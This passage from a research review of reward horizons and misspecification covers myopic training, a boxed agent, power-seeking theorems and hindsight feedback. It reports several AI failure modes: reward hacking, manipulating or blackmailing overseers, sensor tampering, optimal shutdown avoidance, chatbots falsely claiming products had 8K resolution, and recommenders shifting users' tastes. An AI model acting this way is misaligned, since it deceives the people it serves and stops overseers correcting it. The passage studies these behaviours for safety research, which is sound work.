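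Defenders reply that the overseer may be more capable than the agent. For example, two AI systems could debate in front of a human judge, so that the judge and one debater together oversee the other. The agent could then exceed human ability without exceeding its overseer's. Ngo accepts that such methods are worth studying but sees no reason to combine them with myopic training.

The second objection is mathematical. Any approval function A can be turned into an ordinary reward function R that leads to the same behaviour at a chosen discount factor γ:

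R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ · max A(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The subtraction prevents the agent from collecting the same future prospects twice. In the three-state task with γ = 0.9, moving on from the instrumental state yields 19.8 under R, while staying yields 18.6 − 0.9 × 19.8, or about 0.8. The discounted agent moves on, as the myopic agent does.

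Ngo concludes that a short horizon isn't safer in itself. If the overseer's approval equals the best long-run score attainable under a faulty reward, myopic training favours the same hacks as ordinary training on that reward.

A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, because the agent searches for whatever plan collects the most reward. Defenders' main reply is that the errors people are likely to make are less dangerous in approval, because the overseer judges each action separately. Someone watching the boat, for example, would hardly have approved of another circuit of the lagoon. Ngo answers that an attentive overseer could also have stopped the circling with an ordinary penalty.

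The later experiments support each side on a different point. In the test-writing task, both methods used the same feedback, so the difference in results came from the horizon, and the overseer did not have to notice the easy tests. But when approval came from simulated outcomes, hacking returned even at a horizon of one step, as Ngo's argument would predict. The protection comes from combining a short horizon with an overseer who does not reward consequences that nobody understood in advance.

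Ngo also argues that myopia does not stop an agent from manipulating its overseer. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda and might persuade the overseer. A vague prediction would be safer, but Ngo doubts it could guide difficult work, such as choosing bolts for a rocket months before they are needed. Defenders of myopia respond that many separate judgements would have to go wrong in the same direction to produce a dangerous plan. Neither side had experiments on this point.

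Ngo thinks an agent would be very unlikely to discover by accident how to tamper with the training process, so one that did tamper would already have wanted to. In the gridworld, ordinary training led to tampering with a sensor, though the agent had no earlier wish to do so. However, that sensor was a camera only a few moves away, and a real training system would be much harder to reach.

Both sides accept that myopic training does not necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. An agent may have to reason far ahead to work out which action its overseer will approve. Ngo is more open to a compromise in which the overseer approves each action after seeing what followed. This is a form of hindsight feedback, and Ngo acknowledges that it makes manipulation easier.

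### An agent confined to its episode

A designer can also limit the horizon by controlling when an episode ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that maximises its total reward within an episode and ignores everything afterwards. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps.

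The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode's rewards are final. Any power the agent gained outside the room would therefore come too late to increase its total reward for the episode. The operator does not need to approve individual steps under this design and can wait for a finished answer before giving a reward.

The agent can still plan a multi-step hack inside the room. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could safely correct this problem by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode to argue against its previous answer. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, but the operator could thwart this by leaving and doing nothing.

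The agent also has to learn where its rewards come from, which creates a subtler problem. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, including any later changes. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that believed it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that alters the memory after the episode.

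Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such theories by penalising memory use. The agent gives each model of the world an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses to predict events during an episode. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that tracks events outside.

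The safety result rests on two main assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that the agent considers, and the true policy of its human mentor is among the policies it considers. The mentor is a second person who sometimes chooses the agent's actions so that it can learn.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model.

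Under these assumptions, and if nobody tampers with the computer, the agent eventually stops using the dangerous models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It also eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The first assumption requires too many candidate models for anyone to run the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the second from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments, but those programs are a long way from models of the whole world. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long "eventually" takes. For the early episodes, they argue informally that long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make plans there, it will learn that opening the door stops its rewards.

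## Far-sighted agents and the incentive to avoid shutdown

In the examples so far, each reward error favoured its own kind of bad behaviour, such as circling a lagoon or loitering beside a goal. Another argument against long horizons is that very different wrong rewards may all favour avoiding shutdown. An agent usually cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives a far-sighted agent some reason to stay on and keep its options open. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It matters for reward misspecification because designers may need to switch an agent off once they notice that its reward is wrong.

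*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. How widely the theorems apply depends on the optimality criterion.

### Shutdown or three loops

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the paper, Alexander Turner uses a small game in which an agent can take some candy and be stuck with it, or wait and choose between other endings. A similar game can model shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or move to a waiting state, where it spends one step before choosing one of three other states to stay in forever. Every state, including shutdown, has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

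Let s be the reward per step of being shut down, w the reward of the waiting state and m the highest of the three loop rewards. Shutdown is optimal if

s > (1−γ)·w + γ·m.

As γ approaches 0, only s and w matter, and each is equally likely to be higher, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/2. As γ approaches 1, shutdown has to beat all three loops, which happens with probability 1/4. With n loops, that probability is 1/(n+1).

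Between these extremes, the probability that shutdown is optimal depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, it is 1/2 − γ/4, which is already down to 27.5 per cent at γ = 0.9. A ten-step horizon makes little difference here because the loops are only a step away. It makes more difference when the alternatives to shutdown are distant or penalised. The table gives the probability for the original task and two variants. In one, the agent must pass through 100 waiting states, each with its own random reward. In the other, it receives a single penalty of 10 for entering the waiting state, as a designer might impose for resisting an order to shut down.

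| Criterion | One waiting step | 100 waiting steps | One waiting step and a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| γ = 0.9 | 27.5% | 50% | 100% |
| γ = 0.99 | 25.3% | 40.8% | 35.2% |
| γ = 0.999 | 25.0% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| Long-run average or Blackwell optimality | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Under the last two criteria, no delay or one-time penalty, however large, changes the result. An early version of Turner and colleagues' paper illustrates this with a task that has 11 possible endings, one of which is shutdown. If the agent will be shut down unless it intervenes, preventing shutdown is Blackwell optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the intervention.

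### What "most" means

The final version of the paper takes any reward function, which is a list with one number for each state, and considers every way of rearranging those numbers among the states. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting list, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This definition avoids the unrealistic assumption that rewards are independent random draws. The paper also extends it to probability distributions over reward functions.

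In the three-loop task, an agent maximising average reward ends up in shutdown or one of the three loops, whichever has the highest reward. If any list of distinct rewards is assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest of these four rewards in exactly a quarter of the orderings, and the agent prefers to stay on in the other three quarters. This result does not show which ordering a designer would choose. A reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else is a valid reward function, and an agent that maximises it will shut down.

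### What holds at each discount factor

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from the next step onwards:

power(state, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[ V(state) − R(state) ].

Here V is the highest discounted sum of rewards attainable from the state, R is the state's own reward, and the factor in front converts the result to a rate per step. With uniformly distributed rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the waiting state has a power of 3/4 at every discount factor. Yet half of all reward functions still favour shutdown when γ is close to 0, so an action can lead to more power without being optimal more often.

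One of the paper's results covers optimal actions at every γ, but it requires a demanding symmetry. The two actions must lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part must contain a copy of the other, so that swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern of visits available after one action into a pattern available after the other, with the same timing. The three-loop task lacks this symmetry because a shut-down agent stays in one state from the first step, while an agent that avoids shutdown has to pass through the waiting state before it can settle. If that agent could also stay in the waiting state forever, the copy would exist and the result would apply.

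Without the copy, the tendency can reverse at intermediate discount factors. Suppose each reward falls short of 1 by 10^(−T), where T is uniform between 0 and 1,000. The shortfalls then nearly always differ by many orders of magnitude. At γ = 0.5, the waiting path is about as bad as the worse of the waiting state and the best loop, and shutdown beats it 55 per cent of the time. Turner's post describes another small task in which, with a skewed reward distribution, about 91 per cent of reward functions favour the action that leaves no further choice.

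Average reward requires a weaker symmetry because the route to a permanent routine doesn't affect the average. Only the routines themselves, meaning the shares of time a policy spends in each state in the long run, have to match. If one set of routines contains a copy of another, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. So they tend not to end up in any particular single-state loop, such as shutdown, when other loops are available.

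The final paper leaves the extension to discount factors just below 1 for future work. The discount factor may have to be extremely close to 1. With the skewed rewards above, the probability of shutdown gets near 1/4 only once 1−γ is around 10^(−1000).

### Tasks without the symmetry

A critic's counterexample to Turner involves an agent that can stay in its current state or move to the next one, but can't go back. Suppose there are five states, and the last represents shutdown. The first state has the most power, because the agent can still reach all the others from there. But under average reward with independent random rewards, staying there is optimal for only a fifth of reward functions. For the rest, it is optimal to move on and give up power.

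Turner replied that most reward functions, four fifths of them on a street of five places, still favour stopping before the last place. The theorem about where agents end up still holds, but it doesn't imply that they preserve power at each step. That would require the two actions to lead to separate sets of routines, but a car that stays put for now can still reach every place ahead. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained this condition more clearly.

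The same critic argued that the symmetry rarely holds when the environment is random. If the ghost in Pac-Man moves randomly, for example, an immediate game over is certain, but no policy that keeps playing can guarantee a particular ending.

This gap can matter. Suppose that in the three-loop task the agent reaches its chosen loop with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. With uniform rewards, shutdown is optimal about 29 per cent of the time as γ approaches 1, so avoiding it is still usually optimal even though the theorem doesn't apply. With the skewed rewards, shutdown is optimal about 75 per cent of the time, because a small chance of landing in a very bad loop outweighs the benefit of a slightly better one.

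### Thorstad's critique

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes how much it supports fears of a catastrophe. He points out that the usual argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger condition than wanting more options. Most people would find extra money useful, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too.

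Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But avoiding shutdown alone matters for reward misspecification, because an agent that resists shutdown can keep its designers from correcting a faulty reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises an objection about counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three loops outside it, the best place to settle is in Dreamland for 97 per cent of the rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go there.

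Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the conclusion is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the dream states alike, then we can infer little about shutdown from the number of states either.

A defender could answer that real reward functions usually depend on events in the outside world, so they distinguish between many outcomes there and hardly any inside Dreamland. This is a plausible assumption about reward functions, but the theorems were supposed to hold without one.

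Thorstad also argues that an agent maximises the reward it has, so its behaviour under a rearranged reward matters only if training could easily have produced that reward. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent reward function favour one of the three harms, but this gives no reason to expect harm from an agent trained on the original function.

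*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the counting argument. Tarsney treats random goals as a way of expressing ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to think one rearrangement of them more likely than another. On this view, power is useful for most goals, but knowing this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing the goals. It helps more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad's objection has more force for a proxy that designers wrote themselves, and so know something about, than for a learned reward that nobody can inspect.

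Some later work drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the tendency also appears in many "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly meaning those that a change of settings can redirect from one outcome to another. Turner has since become more critical of the original approach. In a note added to the blog post in 2023, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

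### Random rewards and nearly correct ones

A rearranged reward function is usually a very bad proxy for the original. Suppose the true reward per step is 0.8 for shutdown and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three loops. If the proxy is within 0.1 of the true reward in every state, shutdown scores at least 0.7 and each loop scores at most 0.6. An average-reward agent therefore shuts down under every such proxy, even though staying on is optimal under three quarters of the rearrangements.

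The number of alternatives matters more when the true rewards are close. Suppose shutdown is worth 0.50 and every other state is worth 0.45, and the proxy has an independent error in each state, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. The average-reward agent wrongly avoids shutdown 27 per cent of the time with three loops and 49 per cent with a hundred, because the proxy is more likely to overrate at least one of them. An agent with γ close to 0 compares shutdown only with the waiting state, so it wrongly avoids shutdown 12.5 per cent of the time, however many loops there are. The loss in each case is only 0.05 per step, within the 2ε bound.

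These calculations need assumptions about the true reward and the errors that the theorems don't include. In the early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how hard it is to prevent power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour, though they suspect it is hard. They note that reward misspecification is difficult to avoid in practice, and that a proxy within ε of the true reward guarantees only the 2ε/(1−γ) bound on the loss. They also suspect that power-seeking is optimal for many goals people care about, not just for random ones. An agent rewarded each time it cleans a room or makes coffee, for example, can't earn any more reward once it has been deactivated.

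The point about everyday goals is stronger than the counting argument because it concerns rewards people would actually write. If shutdown earns nothing and making coffee earns 0.2 per step, an average-reward agent stays on, regardless of how many other states there are. The proxy may be correct about coffee and omit only the value of obeying a shutdown order. A one-time penalty of 10 for disobeying would deter a discounted agent with an effective horizon below about 50 steps, but not the average-reward agent. If each step of operation earned −0.2 instead, the average-reward agent would prefer to be shut down, like the earlier agent that drove off a ledge to escape a per-step penalty.

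## The case against discounting and short horizons

A short horizon weakens an agent's incentive to resist shutdown only by making the agent give less weight to all later results, including those its designer wants. If the designer cares about performance over months or years, a discount factor chosen for convenience is a specification error, even when every reward is correct. The 2ε bound does not limit the resulting loss. With a perfect reward, ε is zero and the agent loses nothing on its discounted score, but it can still forgo most of the reward the designer could have had.

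### Rewards that come too late

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example with two loops that start from the same junction. The printer loop takes five steps and ends with a reward of 5, while the mail loop takes ten steps and ends with a reward of 20. The mail loop earns 2 per step and the printer loop earns 1, but a discounted agent chooses the printer loop whenever γ is below about 0.803, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about five steps.

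Discounting can also keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting a kind of mathematical hack, describes a corridor with a goal five steps from the start. The steps towards the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal has a total cost of 15 and staying has an infinite cost. But if the discount factor γ is below about 0.916, an effective horizon of about 12 steps, staying has the lower discounted cost.

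Raising γ fixes both examples, but a designer has to know how far to raise it. Dewanto and Gallagher call an artificial discount factor "sensitive and troublesome" for this reason. They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a navigation task. Higher discount factors slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies. The lowest adequate value was about 0.83 in that task, but it changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even within one family of tasks. They found that below this value, the policy with the best long-run average can be only a local maximum of the discounted score. A more thorough search would replace it with a policy that has a worse long-run average. They ask whether it is ethical to run such a policy forever because somebody misspecified the criterion.

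Critics of discounting also point out that researchers commonly train agents on a discounted sum of rewards but then report the undiscounted total over test episodes with a fixed time limit. For the test to match the training criterion, each episode would have to end at random with probability 1−γ per step.

Dewanto and Gallagher acknowledge that discounting has advantages. Its theory holds whatever the structure of the task, whereas average-reward algorithms need to know or assume whether every policy settles into a single set of recurring states. When rewards are sparse, a lower γ may improve the final policy, because the gain in the accuracy of the agent's estimates outweighs the harm from using a less suitable criterion. Their case for average reward is strongest in tasks where every policy keeps returning to every state, because a policy with the highest average reward is then also Blackwell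 optimal.

### Tasks that start again

Average reward is a poor fit for tasks that end at a goal, so Dewanto and Gallagher also propose replacing the final state with a reset state that sends the agent back to the start. The agent then repeats the task endlessly, and finishing sooner lets it collect the next reward sooner.

This changes the earlier example in which the goal was worth 10 and a mistaken bonus added 0.05 for each step before arrival. If the reset counts as one step, an agent that finishes in 20 steps now averages about 0.52 per step, while one that takes 1,000 steps averages about 0.06. The average-reward agent therefore no longer benefits from delaying to collect the bonus.

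However, restarting turns one-off errors into recurring ones. A false reward of 5 collected once in every 50-step episode adds 0.1 to the average reward per step, although it would add nothing if collected once in an endless run.

Maximizing average reward per step over repeated episodes can also favor a different policy than maximizing the total per episode. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a policy's expected total per episode equals its long-run average multiplied by its mean episode length. If one policy earns 10 in five steps and another earns 15 in ten, the second has the higher total, but the first has the higher average, at 2 per step against 1.5. A designer with only one machine to build may want the second policy, while a factory that builds machines all day may want the first.

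### When every step pays something

Schneckenreither raises a separate objection about learning. Most games give no reward until somebody wins or loses, but a business makes a profit or a loss every day. When rewards are this frequent, the gain term, g/(1−γ), dominates the discounted values the agent has to learn.

One of his experiments used a grid of 25 squares. A move within the grid earned a random reward between 0 and 8, with an average of 4, and trying to leave the grid reduced that reward by 1. The goal square gave a reward of 10 and then sent the agent to a random square. The best policy earns 5.2 per step, so at γ = 0.99 every state has a value of roughly 520. Being one step closer to the goal adds only about 1.2 to that.

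A learning agent usually starts with all its value estimates at zero and raises them as it gains experience. Estimates for frequently visited states rise first, which makes those states look better than the rest and draws the agent back to them. After a million steps in one run, Q-learning's estimates were almost 400 for moves in a corner of the grid and about 100 for the goal.

Schneckenreither's alternative estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it before learning the remaining differences. He trained each method for 500,000 steps, tested it for 10,000 and repeated this 40 times:

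| Method | Total reward in the test | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average subtracted, γ = 0.99 | 51,894 | 5.0 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | 34,409 | 7,662 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.999 | 33,932 | 7,379 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.5 | 30,172 | 9,999 |

Heading straight for the goal is optimal at any γ above 0, because every move inside the grid gives the same average reward and only the goal gives more. Q-learning failed to find that policy, so the discounted criterion did not cause the problem. The experiment does show that a constant bonus can ruin an agent's behaviour by making the right policy harder to learn, even though the bonus doesn't change how policies rank in an endless task.

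### Averaging makes the discount factor disappear

A fairer way to judge a policy under discounting is to average its discounted value over all the states it visits, instead of measuring it from one starting point. The discount factor then no longer affects which policy is best. Dewanto and Gallagher derive this result and note that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto also prove it in their 2018 textbook.

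Fix a policy, and let d(s) be the share of time it spends in state s in the long run. Let r(s) be its expected reward there and p(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. Its discounted value from s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

v(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ p(s, s′) · v(s′), summed over s′.

Now multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. On the left is the average discounted value, A. The first term on the right becomes Σ d(s)·r(s), which is the gain g. In the second term, each v(s′) is multiplied by Σ d(s)·p(s, s′), the share of time the policy spends arriving in s′. In the long run that is simply d(s′), so the term equals γ·A. Therefore

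A = g + γ·A, which gives A = g/(1−γ).

Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, A ranks policies in the same order as gain. The discounting cancels out because a reward that is distant from one state is close to another. Each reward is counted from all the states that lead up to it, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ).

The two loops illustrate the difference between measuring from the junction and averaging:

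| γ | Printer loop, from the junction | Mail loop, from the junction | Printer loop, averaged | Mail loop, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 191 | 100 | 200 |

Ordinary algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the agent's current state, rather than maximising the averaged score. So an agent at the junction with γ = 0.5 still takes the printer loop.

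The identity also matters for anyone who lowers γ as a safety measure. In the three-state task from the case against average reward, an ordinary discounted agent with γ = 0.9 escaped the trap. An agent that maximised the averaged discounted value would fall into it at every γ, because it would in effect be maximising average reward.

### Agents that cannot represent every policy

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, turn this into a more fundamental criticism. They consider continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre, and agents that cannot store a separate action for every state, such as a neural network with a limited number of parameters.

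Under discounting, a policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can represent every policy. Otherwise, the best representable policy from one state may not be the best from another, and the definition doesn't specify which state matters more.

A small example, which is this reference's own, makes the problem concrete. An agent alternates between two rooms that look identical to it, so it must behave the same way in both. Pressing left earns 1 in the first room and nothing in the second, while pressing right earns nothing in the first and 1.05 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are:

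| Policy | Starting in the first room | Starting in the second room | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always right | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Neither policy is better in both rooms, and choosing at random doesn't help. Average reward gives each policy a single number, so we can always tell which is best.

Naik and colleagues consider several ways to defend discounting. Weighting states by how likely the agent is to start in them puts too much emphasis on the beginning of an interaction that never ends. Weighting them by how often the policy visits them gives the average reward, by the identity above. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to the average reward, or to Blackwell optimality, whose threshold for γ is unknown. They conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly.

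The title overstates what the argument proves. Discounted value from a fixed starting distribution is a well-defined score, and many algorithms that adjust a policy's parameters aim to maximise it. Naik and colleagues reject it because it seems unsuitable for endless tasks, but they accept that scores based on other chosen weights could be useful in some applications. The argument also doesn't apply to episodic tasks, where total reward is a natural objective, or to agents that can represent every policy. Where γ represents a real interest rate or a real risk that the task will end, early rewards do deserve more weight.

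More importantly for misspecification, the critique assumes that the reward is correct. It shows that average reward better expresses some designers' aims, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent maximising the average of a faulty proxy will do less harm.

### Feedback on first impressions

Feedback can also introduce a short horizon. People who rate an AI system's answer as soon as they receive it have to guess how useful it will be, and the answer can influence their guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether immediate rating rewards misleading advice and whether delaying the rating until the consequences are known helps.

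They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. After the conversation the shopper bought one product or none. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

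A larger language model simulated the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations. In the standard version, it judged them right after the chatbot gave its advice. In the hindsight version, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the shopper had bought was 8K. Each shopping chatbot trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' true score fell. For the small model Llama-2-7B, trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the results were:

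| Feedback | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A shopper who bought nothing would have done better than one who followed the first chatbot's advice. In one conversation, that chatbot claimed two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none did. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. Hindsight still helped when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, and the true score was 0.12.

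Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only first impressions would have slightly preferred the misleading version. The participants shopped for assigned requirements, did not spend their own money, and read answers prepared in advance, so the size of the effect in real shops is uncertain. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing more about the products, so their feedback in hindsight would not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

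The amount of hindsight needed depends on how far ahead the person cares. Liang and colleagues proved that, after N steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most γ^(N+1)/(1−γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the person's own discount factor. For γ = 0.9, this limit falls to about 0.05 times the range after 50 steps, but for γ = 0.99 it is still about 0.65 times the range after 500 steps.

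### The judge's horizon and the optimizer's horizon

Liang and colleagues changed how much of the aftermath the judge had seen before judging the chatbot's advice. In both versions the chatbot received one judgement for its advice, so its training horizon stayed the same. These results are therefore not direct evidence against myopic training.

The judge's horizon is how far ahead the judge considers consequences when making a single judgement. The optimizer's horizon is how many later judgements the training program credits to an earlier action. Much of the disagreement about short horizons comes from confusing the two.

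| | Training credits an action only with its own judgement | Training also credits it with later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Judge considers the immediate result | Misleading shopping advice | The boat that circles the lagoon |
| Judge predicts the consequences | MONA with an overseer's foresight | An agent can prepare its overseer to approve of something later |
| Judge observes the consequences | Shopping advice with hindsight | Ordinary training on outcomes, which rewards multi-step hacks |

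Farquhar and colleagues agree with Liang and colleagues that a judge should care about the future, but they disagree about whether the judge should predict the consequences or see them. Liang and colleagues distrust predictions because an agent can persuade the judge to make an optimistic one, whereas Farquhar and colleagues distrust outcomes because a plan that nobody understands may produce a good-looking result by hacking the reward.

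Reward hacking returned in MONA's loan task when simulated outcomes were used, because the agent could steer the simulation. In the shopping task, the chatbot could influence what the shopper bought, but nothing it said about a television could change the television's resolution in the simulation. Rating in hindsight is therefore safest when the outcome depends on facts the agent can't control. If the agent could also edit the product database, a longer wait before the rating would give it a reason to do so.

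An agent with a short horizon can perform well over the long run if its reward is constructed from long-run totals. Tessler and Mannor trained a program to compare stretches of an agent's experience by their total undiscounted reward and to construct a new reward that ranks them the same way under discounting. On the hopping robot, this improved long-run performance at every discount factor γ up to 0.99. They proved that a suitable reward exists for any γ above 0, though it may have to change over time. At γ = 0, a new reward can still make the right policy optimal, but it can't rank whole stretches of experience correctly. As in Ngo's objection to myopic training, the method would also pass on any error in the undiscounted total, so the boat could learn to circle the lagoon even with a short horizon.

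Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period have the opposite combination. Each click reflects an immediate reaction, but the system can gain by changing what the user will click on later. In an invented example, a user clicks on half of the items that suit their present tastes. The system could spend ten steps showing items that the user clicks on only 30 per cent of the time, after which the user's tastes have shifted and the rate is 60 per cent forever. Changing the user's tastes gives a higher return at any effective horizon above about 25 steps, and also under average reward. A system with a shorter horizon would leave the user's tastes alone, though it could still promote misleading headlines.

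In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues warned that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to change users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. In their simulations, recommenders trained to keep preference changes within limits considered safe could avoid manipulation and still attract engagement.

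People might not recognize this kind of harm even in hindsight. Liang and colleagues assume that a person's preferences are fixed, so a disappointed shopper can report being disappointed. But if recommendations change a user's tastes, the user may later sincerely approve of those recommendations.

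## Experiments that change the criterion and measure the result

An experiment can isolate the effect of the criterion by training agents on the same faulty proxy reward under different criteria and scoring them all by the true reward. The horizon sweep in MONA's camera gridworld did this for one exploit that the researchers had built in. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports the most thorough tests on rewards given by people. Participants watched an agent and pressed one key to praise it and another to punish it. A program turned the key presses into a reward function, which served as the proxy. The true aim was to reach a goal as quickly as possible.

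### Nineteen trainers and a car

In mountain car, a common test problem, an agent drives a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills until it reaches the top of one. In an earlier study, 19 people had trained such agents. Knox and Stone fitted a reward function to each person's key presses and froze it, which gave them 19 proxies. They then trained new agents on each proxy at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and they measured its final performance over the last 500 attempts.

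At γ = 1, the agents got the worst possible score under all 19 proxies, which means they never reached the hilltop. At γ = 0.99, they got that score under 18. Yet under every proxy, the agent collected more proxy reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Below γ = 1, each fall in performance from one discount factor to the next was roughly proportional to the rise in proxy reward. The far-sighted agents did badly because they had learned the proxy well. At γ = 1, they drove well for a while, then dropped quickly to the worst score. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and each was driving in a loop.

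### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the conference paper that first reported these results. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. At γ = 1, no reward for finishing can outweigh repeating such a circuit forever, as with the boat in the lagoon. Even at γ = 0.99, a circuit that gives a reward of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may exceed any reward the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

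People create these circuits because they praise more than they punish. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards during the first quarter of training, when the agents were usually at their worst. Of 46 trainers from Knox and Stone's earlier work, 45 gave more praise than punishment overall, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

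Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without identifying it. For agents that learned from human reward, they used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, well below the usual values for programmed rewards. The one exception was a discount factor of 0.99, but that agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so its effective horizon was half a second.

A weakness of the mountain-car result is that the 19 people had trained agents that maximized only immediate reward. Someone who teaches such an agent may get into the habit of praising each good move, and they might have trained a far-sighted agent differently.

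### Training far-sighted agents live

To remove this mismatch, Knox and Stone had people train agents that already used the discount factor under test. They recruited trainers online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer got an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Between moves, the agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times, so it nearly always did what was best under its current reward model. A weak learning algorithm was therefore unlikely to be the cause of a failure. Training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 moves.

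The analysis covered 42 trainers, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor γ. Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. The rate of full success differed significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

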